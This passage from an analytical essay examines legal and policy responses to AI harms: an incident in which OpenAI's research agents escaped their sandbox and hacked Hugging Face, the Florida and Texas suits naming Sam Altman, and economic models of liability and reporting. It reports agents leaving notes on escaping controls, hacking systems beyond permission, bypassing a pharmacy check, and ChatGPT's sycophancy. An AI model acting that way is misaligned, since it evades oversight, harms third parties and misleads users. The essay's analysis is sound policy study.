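Civil law offers more options. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and the earlier alerts would make it much easier to show that a break-in was foreseeable than it would be to show foreseeability in the pharmacy case. Ohm also pointed to product liability and to laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. The hacking Act lets victims sue too, but only over a violation of the Act, so intent would again be at issue, and it expressly excludes claims about negligently designed software. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear-cut answer. California's new law on the most advanced AI models didn't require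 OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Culprit, payment or control

Some reactions over the next three months were aimed at finding a person or company guilty. Others were aimed at getting compensation for harm or controlling what AI companies do next.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Target | What it sought |
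|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's demands | July | OpenAI | Payment, and the agents' records |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Developers of the most advanced systems | Control |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | OpenAI, through its chief executive | Control, with a threat of legal action |
| Alabama's investigation | 24 August | OpenAI | Possibly a culprit |
| LASST's lawsuit | 29 September | OpenAI | Control |
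| White House commitments | 29 September | The companies that signed | Voluntary control |
| Paul Ohm's proposals | 30 September | Developers and deployers | Mainly payment |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | 1 October | Developers, operators and perhaps executives | A culprit and payment |
| CLAIM Act | 7 October | Developers | Payment |

Hugging Face, the victim, was among the least punitive. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He then asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that neither request was a lawsuit and that OpenAI had not agreed to either. The request for records is closer to a demand for answerability than for punishment.

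Congress reacted within days. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm (news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), whether or not anyone was at fault.

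Attorneys general from 15 states wrote a much angrier letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and argued that it had been "on notice" of the danger. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that staff struggled to keep up with the volume of data. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run one safely.

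The letter says OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but it doesn't accuse Altman or any other individual of a crime. It is normal to address a complaint to a chief executive, so this is weak evidence that the states wanted to blame Altman personally. Alabama, one of the signatories, later opened an investigation of the company, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

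LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer access law. It seeks an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The agents didn't hack LASST, so the court may first have to decide whether LASST is entitled to sue.

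AI executives met President Trump on the day LASST filed, and several signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for layers of controls and audits and holds each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Other proposals in Congress also aimed at control. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed standards for identifying agents on a network. In Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Gottheimer said companies would then "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would help find the responsible company but wouldn't make it liable. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI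 Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

No junior employee became a moral crumple zone, although the staff on call on 27 June could have. They advised that the test could continue, which looks much worse in hindsight. OpenAI's report doesn't name them, and the officials who reacted targeted the company. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility can be divided among a model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that deploys an agent and the user who gives it a task. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no customer to take two thirds of the fault, as the driver George McGee did in the Tesla case.

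Letters and bills show what officials thought worth doing, which may differ from what the public wanted. A poll that found strong support for regulating AI wouldn't show that people wanted punishment either, because they can want an emergency shutdown power, or want companies to pay for harm, without wanting anyone punished. To test Danaher's psychological claim, a pollster would have to ask whether people wanted a particular executive or company punished, and whether they would still want that after the victim had been compensated.

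### Paul Ohm's case for strict liability

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the 30 September hearing on "rogue" AI agents. He had earlier sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation to testify. OpenAI said it received the invitation five days before the hearing.

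Hawley said of liability, "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm's proposals would do roughly that. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the hacking Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Liu reports that he would also extend strict liability to damage to critical infrastructure.

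Strict liability would avoid the problem with intent. Ohm thought courts could adapt existing civil law to such cases, as they did for earlier technologies, but he expected years of confusing decisions if Congress left the matter to them.

Strict liability in this form would probably not have covered the incident that prompted the hearing. The agents injured nobody, and a site for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would have had to rely on the other proposal, the new right to sue. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

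### The bill that threatens prison

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It is the clearest attempt to provide someone to blame. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

The most detailed account of its terms is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the hacking Act to create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

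- **Operators**, if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers**, if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking and know, or should know, that their agent is able to hack.

Federal and state prosecutors could bring charges against either group, including for attempts and conspiracies.

The rule for developers would be a large change because "reasonable precautions" and "should know" are the language of negligence. A developer could commit a crime through carelessness that would normally lead only to damages. Roll Call, which described the plan before the senators announced it, said that firms would be liable for "reckless" design. That would be much harder to prove, since recklessness usually means that someone was aware of the risk and ignored it. How much of the usual guilty-mind requirement remains will depend on the final wording.

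OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. Under the negligence version, the main question at trial would be whether its precautions were reasonable, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be central. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress can't use the bill to punish anyone for what happened in July.

Murphy says that executives could go to prison, but the reported terms also don't specify which ones. Without a rule like the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors would have to connect a particular executive with a missing precaution, and they might fail for the same reason as in the *Herald* case. Because the bill concerns hacking, it would not help the family in the pharmacy case, where the agent bypassed a check on a system it had permission to use.

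Accounts differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to, and Hawley's office said only that they had "announced" it, in a release also carried by Targeted News Service. The bill faces opposition. Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House, and most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The Department of Justice's guidance in December did not change the elements of any federal offence.

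This is still some of the best evidence for the political claim. Within three months of an AI incident in which nobody was hurt, two senators from opposite parties had proposed to weaken the requirement of a guilty mind and talked about imprisoning executives. By comparison, British families waited two decades for a law that punished only companies. But proposing a bill is easy, and Hawley said liability would make companies pay more attention to safety. Retribution may have been part of the motive, though the proposal doesn't prove it, and most of the other steps involved demands for control or money.

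### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began tightening its controls before any legislature or court could act. On 20 July, it stopped the hacking test and cut back its research systems' internet access. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model. It later promised stronger isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to how it trains models and a central process for handling incidents. In August, it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems.

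Punishment can't have caused these improvements, because OpenAI hadn't been punished when it made them. The same was true of Uber's changes after the Tempe crash. The prospect of liability may have contributed, since state officials were already threatening action and OpenAI was preparing to go public. Embarrassment and the wish to keep its models under control would also explain much of the response. It is harder to say whether the changes work. OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and controls from its public products can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but the intrusion happened in a research setting where the company had deliberately left out such protections.

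The attorneys general's demand involves a trade-off, because tests of this kind carry a risk of escape but also let a developer find out what a model can do before releasing it. A company that stopped testing might also look less blameworthy after an accident, as the carmaker in Viscusi's experiment did when it had never analysed the risk. The words "should know" in the Hawley–Murphy proposal would reduce that advantage, because a developer that chose not to test for hacking could still be guilty.

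## Florida and Texas sue OpenAI and its chief executive

The officials who reacted to the Hugging Face intrusion targeted OpenAI as a company. Florida and Texas have sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's conversations with its users. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 and Texas on 23 October. Both suits are civil, so Altman could have to pay money or obey court orders, but he could not go to prison.

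### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) covers most criticisms of ChatGPT, including invented court rulings, bad tax advice, addicted teenagers and the collection of young children's data without their parents' consent. The gravest allegations concern deaths. In April 2025, a student at Florida State University shot two people dead and wounded six. He had asked ChatGPT how much publicity shootings attract and when the student union was busiest. He and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270 messages, according to court documents cited in The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The state also cites the killing of two University of South Florida students and several suicides, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who allegedly had ChatGPT's help in planning his death.

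Florida argues that many of these harms follow from how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. The chatbot flatters people, agrees with them and writes as if it had feelings, which keeps them talking, produces training data and sells subscriptions. One man came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined his logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges.

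The complaint has ten counts, and Altman is a defendant in nine of them.

| Claim | Counts | What Florida alleges | Against Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices | 4 | OpenAI misled consumers, sold them a dangerous product and collected children's data unlawfully | Yes |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | The defendants took too little care, and consciously disregarded the danger | Yes |
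| Strict product liability | 2 | ChatGPT is defective in design and lacks proper warnings | Yes |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | No |
| Public nuisance | 1 | The product harms public health | Yes |

The state wants damages, court orders and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. A violation counts as wilful even if the defendant didn't know the conduct was unfair or deceptive but should have, so an executive could have to pay the penalty for being careless.

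### The case against Altman himself

Florida says it wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Its complaint devotes 31 paragraphs to his career, relying heavily on a *New Yorker* article. Employees at his first company twice tried to remove him, and partners at Y Combinator, the startup investor he later ran, asked him to resign. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it, but he returned within days.

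Most of this has little to do with consumers in Florida, because the people he allegedly misled were colleagues, business partners and directors. That may be why the state left him out of the fraud count, which concerns what OpenAI told the public.

A few of the allegations are closer to the harm:

- Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.
- In December 2022, he told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a coming model, GPT-4. The panel had not approved some of them.
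- In 2024, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of its own GPT-4o to the day before. Testing took one week instead of months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them".
- He promoted a later model, GPT-5, as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket.

### When an officer is personally liable

In American civil law, a company is a separate legal person, so its officers aren't liable for its debts or wrongs simply because they run it. But courts generally hold an officer liable alongside the company if he took part in the wrong, directed it or knowingly approved it, even if he did so for the company. A chief executive who tells customers that a heater is safe when she knows it isn't will be liable, but she normally won't be if her sales staff tell the same lie without her knowledge. The criminal rule applied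 to John Park over rats in a warehouse is harsher, since his authority to prevent the violation was enough to convict him.

The details vary by state and type of claim. When Florida sues under its consumer law, an appeals court there has accepted proof that a defendant had some control over the deceptive practice in place of proof that the defendant took part in it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a homebuilder's sales agent was personally liable under the state's consumer law for false statements he had made on the company's behalf. But in 1996 it refused to let a worker who had hurt his back sue two of his employer's officers for negligence, because the duty to provide safe equipment belonged to the company, not them.

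A ruling about Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is probably the best guide to Altman's position. Families had sued over harm to children from Facebook and Instagram and accused Zuckerberg of concealing the risks. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims against him personally. She held that controlling a company's activity does not by itself make an executive personally liable, and that the families had not specified what Zuckerberg did wrong.

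Florida's lawyers evidently wrote with this rule in mind, because they say Altman "actively and personally participated" in the misconduct. But that is a legal conclusion, and a judge will look for facts to support it. The claim that he generally controlled OpenAI is the kind that failed against Zuckerberg. The GPT-4o allegation is much stronger because, if true, it shows that Altman took part by making a specific safety decision against his staff's advice.

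Florida would still have to link that decision to someone's injury. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but they do not include the Florida State gunman or the man accused of the University of South Florida killings. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had been too eager to please, but that admission concerned an April 2025 update, almost a year after the launch that Altman allegedly rushed. The state would need to show that longer testing in 2024 would have revealed the flaw and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

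The product liability counts are the hardest to apply to Altman, because strict liability falls on whoever makes or sells a product, and he does neither in his own name. The consumer counts are the easiest to apply, because they allow the looser test of control and because he himself promised the public PhD-level experts, although a court might dismiss that promise as ordinary sales talk.

### Texas's narrower suit

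The Texas suit has two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act, a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Because Texas doesn't claim negligence, it avoids the difficulty that defeated the injured worker in 1996. Attorney General Ken Paxton wants $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). He also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to appoint an evaluator who would have to approve any new model.

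The Texas petition opens with Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but would create great companies first. *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) mentions nothing else that the state attributes to Altman alone. The remark may turn a jury against him, but he made it seven years before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show that he helped to mislead Texans about the product. Unless Texas can prove something like the GPT-4o decision, its case against him depends mostly on his position as chief executive.

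The SCOPE Act count also has a weakness. Most of that law covers services where users meet one another and post material that others can see, which hardly describes a private conversation with a chatbot. *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) makes this point in an analysis written by ChatGPT, the defendant's own product, but the limit is in the statute itself.

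### OpenAI's replies and the rulings so far

OpenAI told reporters that it had worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards. It gave almost the same answer to both states, saying it wants to help develop policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". This argument is convenient for OpenAI, but an order against one developer would not bind its competitors.

OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in the dozens of private suits against it. In October, it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. A victim's widow has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow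 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If ChatGPT isn't a product, Florida's two strict liability counts fail against every defendant, including Altman.

The main ruling in Florida's case so far is about which court should hear it. The case had moved to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon was assigned to it, and Florida asked to have it sent back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The federal court sent it back in September, finding that it did not have jurisdiction over state consumer claims just because they rest on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

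On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary order that, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, note that the motion cites new evidence: the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also uses OpenAI's public support for regulation against it, saying the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. No ruling has been reported on the motion, or on whether Altman can be personally liable.

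### A criminal investigation and two proposed laws

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also opened a criminal investigation over the Florida State shooting. The title of his announcement, listed in AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026), names OpenAI and ChatGPT as the subjects but no person. A person is normally guilty of helping with a crime only if they intended it to happen, so prosecutors would have to find an employee who knew what the student was planning and wanted to help. That seems very unlikely, and much the same obstacle protects OpenAI from the federal hacking law.

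Uthmeier has since proposed a law for cases in which chatbots take part in crimes. Technology companies would face heavy fines, have to pay victims and be subject to outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. These penalties all fall on companies rather than executives, even though Uthmeier is the official who did most to make Altman a defendant.

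The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is less clear about whether it targets companies or individuals. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to check their users' ages. As introduced, it would also make it a crime to design or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexual conduct or encourages suicide or violence. The offence applies to any "person", a term that in federal law includes companies as well as individuals. The penalty is a fine of up to $100,000, with no prison sentence, unlike in Hawley's later bill on AI agents.

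### A public culprit or a lawyer's tactic

Florida's long account of Altman's character suggests that the state wanted to give the public a culprit. Whether his colleagues at Loopt trusted him has almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT is defective, though it matters to anyone deciding whether he deserves to suffer. Uthmeier also addressed him personally in a video, challenging him to join the state's request if he meant what he said about slowing down. Singling him out might appeal to people because, in Tang and Gray's experiments, punishing a company was more satisfying when it had a prominent chief executive.

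The other explanation is that lawyers often sue executives to pressure companies to settle. Raine's parents had named Altman as a defendant in August 2025, before any state did. The Texas suit also looks partly copied from Florida's, so Texas may have named Altman because Florida did. The lawyer Ashley Keller represents both states, and Paxton's press release repeats nearly word for word a sentence from Florida's complaint about mass shooters, suicides and lost critical thinking skills.

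Uthmeier was also campaigning for a full term when he sued, and Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate. Elon Musk, Altman's rival and former partner, was Paxton's largest single donor and had spent nearly $200 million to support him. Paxton had already been suing technology companies for months. Over a few days in May, he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp, and Discord, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). The Discord suit came just before his party's runoff, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

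These explanations overlap, because naming Altman can win votes only if some voters want to see him blamed. Researchers could measure that with a survey experiment, telling some people that their state was suing OpenAI and others that it was suing OpenAI and Altman, then comparing support for the attorney general. A count of similar suits would also help. If states name chief executives just as often when the public has never heard of them, the practice is routine. Mealey's *Texas Sues Netflix, Alleging Data Sharing Consumer Protection Law Violations* (2026) describes a suit against the company alone under the same Texas law, but one case is little evidence. The terms of any settlement would be better evidence. A state that used Altman for leverage would drop him in return for money and new safeguards, while one that wanted a culprit would insist on a payment or an admission from him. For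 now, tactics and politics explain the Texas suit well enough, but in Florida the demand for a culprit probably played some part too.

### Less autonomy and more human decisions

ChatGPT answered people who then acted, whereas the Hugging Face agents acted by themselves. The Florida State shooting did not leave a retribution gap, because the gunman was an obvious person to punish, but Florida still wanted to hold OpenAI responsible. The suicides come closer to the gap Danaher described, because no living person inflicted the harm.

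ChatGPT's lower autonomy also makes it easier to blame an executive. People at OpenAI decided how agreeable ChatGPT should be and when to release it, and Florida can claim that Altman made some of those decisions himself. In the pharmacy case, the developer's chief executive did not overrule anyone, so the family would have no claim against her under the personal-participation rule.

Neither suit has yet changed the law or, as far as anyone can show, made ChatGPT safer. OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering update in April 2025, after users complained, and added parental controls that September, soon after Raine's parents sued. Both changes came well before any state sued Altman. The orders Florida and Texas want would do much more, because they would put new models under outside review. But a court could impose that review on OpenAI alone, without finding that Altman did anything wrong.

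## How blaming individuals changes incentives for safety

None of the AI cases so far shows whether punishing individuals makes AI safer, but economists have a simple model of how liability affects precautions. Aviation and medicine offer narrower evidence about whether people who fear blame stop reporting mistakes.

### When a safeguard is worth its price

Liability affects both whether people take up a risky activity and how much care they take, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). In the standard model, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability.

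Suppose a firm can pay $200,000 for a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 1%. The safeguard lowers the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000, a saving of $400,000. A firm that has to pay for all the harm will buy it. A firm that has to pay for only 30% of the harm won't, because it would save only $120,000. The firm will buy the safeguard only if it bears more than half of the harm. Jurors can easily assign a firm a smaller share than that, as one mock juror did by giving the deployer 30% of the fault once the law ruled out blaming the AI.

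Shifting blame to a user can improve safety if the user can prevent the accident. Rafaela Vasquez could have braked, and a driver who expects punishment may watch the road. But punishing the pharmacist would not have repaired the agent. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews research suggesting that developers can usually prevent AI harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous.

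The dividing line also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the firm still pays for accidents that happen despite the safeguard. Under negligence, it owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so buying the safeguard removes its entire share of the $500,000. The firm will therefore buy the safeguard if it would otherwise bear more than 40% of the harm. Negligence thus preserves the incentive to buy slightly better when blame is misplaced, provided that courts can tell which safeguards a careful firm would have bought.

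### Why a company's liability may not be enough

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If the firm in the example has only $3 million, the safeguard reduces its expected loss by 4% of $3 million, or $120,000, and the firm will skip the safeguard even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The problem would be much worse for an AI accident that cost billions.

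There is good evidence that this happens in practice. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set the premiums partly by each driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

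The Texas law worked without punishing any individual, which weakens the argument that personal liability is necessary because some firms can't pay. However, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but less careful otherwise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could make the leading AI developers safer, but only if governments required cover for catastrophes and encouraged a specialised insurer to provide it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

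Even when a company is rich enough to pay for all the harm it causes, the managers who make its decisions don't bear that cost. The $200,000 for the safeguard comes out of this year's budget, while the accident may happen after the manager has changed jobs. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay or promotion depends on short-term profits. A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, who may know nothing about the safeguard. This matters less in small firms, where the owners are usually also the managers. More than 95% of the companies convicted in American federal courts between 1984 and 1988 had only a few owners, but the leading AI developers are not firms of that kind.

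Buell's *Criminally Bad Management* (2017) starts from the view that people turn to criminal law because civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave. Damages against managers personally are a weak remedy, because few managers could pay for a catastrophe. Arlen and Kraakman argue that the company ends up bearing its employees' liability for accidents anyway, by reimbursing them or paying higher wages. A company can't serve a manager's prison sentence, but prison is expensive, and courts hesitate to impose long terms for minor wrongs.

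### Why a company might prefer not to look

The model so far assumes that the firm knows about the danger, but the firm may have to look for it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that liability can discourage a firm from looking. Monitoring staff deters some wrongdoing, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

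Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company whose employees commit five offences if it doesn't monitor them. The authorities detect one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, employees commit only three offences, but the authorities detect half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. The company therefore won't monitor, and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

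They would solve this by giving much lower penalties to companies that monitor, investigate and report, while still making them pay for the harm. The discount has to be large. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argued that the federal sentencing discounts introduced in 1991 were too small, and noted that crimes at publicly held companies went on for as long after the change as before. The Department of Justice's later policy of not prosecuting companies that report themselves is a much stronger incentive. But a compliance programme can exist mainly on paper, and *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that having one should not by itself exempt a company from liability.

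Arlen's argument concerns punishing companies for what their employees do, but a similar problem arises with tests of an AI system. Suppose the company in the earlier example must run a $50,000 test to find the flaw before it can spend $200,000 on fixing it. The test and the repair together cost $250,000 and still save $400,000. But they leave a 1% chance of an accident, and if one happens, the victim's lawyers will find the test report. Jurors may take the report as proof that the company knew about the danger, and award punitive damages that they would not have awarded if the company had never run the test.

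| | Never tests | Tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Test and repair | $0 | $250,000 |
| Expected compensation | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected punitive damages | $0 | 1% of the award |

Testing is cheaper only if the punitive award is below $15 million, which is one and a half times the compensation. The Miami jury's punitive award against Tesla was nearly five times the company's share of the compensation. The table probably overstates the problem, because jurors in Viscusi's experiment also punished the carmaker that had done no analysis, though less heavily.

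A manager has more reason than the company to avoid the test. She normally pays none of the compensation, so she cares mainly about her own punishment. If the law punishes only managers who knew about a flaw, her risk of punishment is zero if she doesn't test and 1% if she does. Any penalty then discourages testing, and a prison sentence does so more than a fine. If the law also punishes managers who should have tested, her risk is 5% without the test and at most 1% with it. The same prison sentence can therefore encourage or discourage testing, depending on whether ignorance is a defence.

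*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) predicted that AI companies might avoid investigating what their models output, or why, if liability required recklessness. There is little evidence yet on whether they do. However, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, though it may have expected the truth to come out anyway.

### Too much caution, and nobody to do the job

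Fear of punishment can also make people too careful. Suppose a second safeguard costs $600,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will refuse it. A manager who fears prison may buy it, because she is spending the company's money to protect herself. When a catastrophe would cause more harm than the company could ever pay for, the company has too little reason to be careful, and the manager's extra caution might usefully offset that.

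Excessive caution in ordinary services also does harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* warns that strict rules on false statements could produce systems that say only flattering things about people, or nothing at all. The pharmacy chain's managers could protect themselves by making the agent refuse every prescription that carries a warning. Several hundred people would wait for their medicine, and prosecutors would be unlikely to trace any resulting illness to the managers.

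The people best qualified to prevent accidents might also turn down jobs that carry the blame for them. In 2004, after an Italian court gave long prison sentences to an air traffic controller and three administrators over a runway collision in Milan, Flight International asked whether European controllers would stay in their profession, which was already short of staff. The magazine gave no figures for resignations. A company might also fill a dangerous post with someone who has the title but little authority. That would fit Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999), which describes companies and their staff repeatedly trying to shift the risk of liability onto each other.

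### What pilots and controllers report

The best evidence on blame and concealment comes from aviation, where a near miss can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it.

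The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. The system has received over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. NASA concedes that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable".

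Denmark provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced its aviation regulator to disclose the contents of the reports it received. By 1998, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). A 2001 law then made reports confidential and protected the people who made them from prosecution. Reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's own account in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

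The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't all be due to the protection from punishment. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that flying became safer. The most suggestive figures are for private aircraft that entered runways without permission. The regulator recorded 23 cases in 2002 and 52 in 2003, then 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. Reports had helped it identify the problem and start a safety campaign in late 2002. But most of the cases came from one airport with a complicated layout, so the fall may not be good evidence about the rest of the country.

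The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998, a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam when the pilots saw a jumbo jet under tow across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon cites figures from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, showing that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%. The prosecution seems to have discouraged reporting even without a penalty. But Flight International noted that Eurocontrol had not seen a similar fall across Europe. In *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) used 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires and linked prosecution with less willingness to report "in some fields". He had worked for both the Dutch aviation police and the air traffic service, so he knew the subject well but was not a detached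 observer.

Safety can improve for reasons other than better reporting, even when people remain afraid to report incidents. According to FlightGlobal, a study for Eurocontrol found that European air traffic control had become safer in every respect except incident reporting.

Lenient schemes can also go wrong. In January 2006, a running jet engine killed a mechanic in El Paso, Texas. Within a day, the two pilots reported the accident to a programme that protects airline staff who admit mistakes, and the committee in charge accepted their report. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) argued that accepting it defeated the programme's purpose, because investigators would have examined a fatal accident anyway. It also found that some airlines kept reporting the same problems, and that some committees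 treated the programme as an amnesty. Pilots at several airlines left the programme because they disagreed with the action taken after reports. In 2015, the FAA began using more counselling and training and fewer penalties, but by May 2023 it had not evaluated whether this made flying safer, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*.

### Blame in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to copy aviation's approach. *Understanding nurses' and physicians' fear of repercussions for reporting errors* describes a move from blaming the person who erred to looking for faults in the system, but nurses' answers suggest that this move hasn't gone far. In *Patient Safety Culture in the Context of Critical Care*, only 25.7% of answers indicated that the response to errors was non-punitive. *Patient-Safety Culture among Emergency and Critical Care Nurses* found 27.3%. In one study reviewed in *Experiences and Perceptions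 of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 53% of nurses said that colleagues blamed them when an error occurred.

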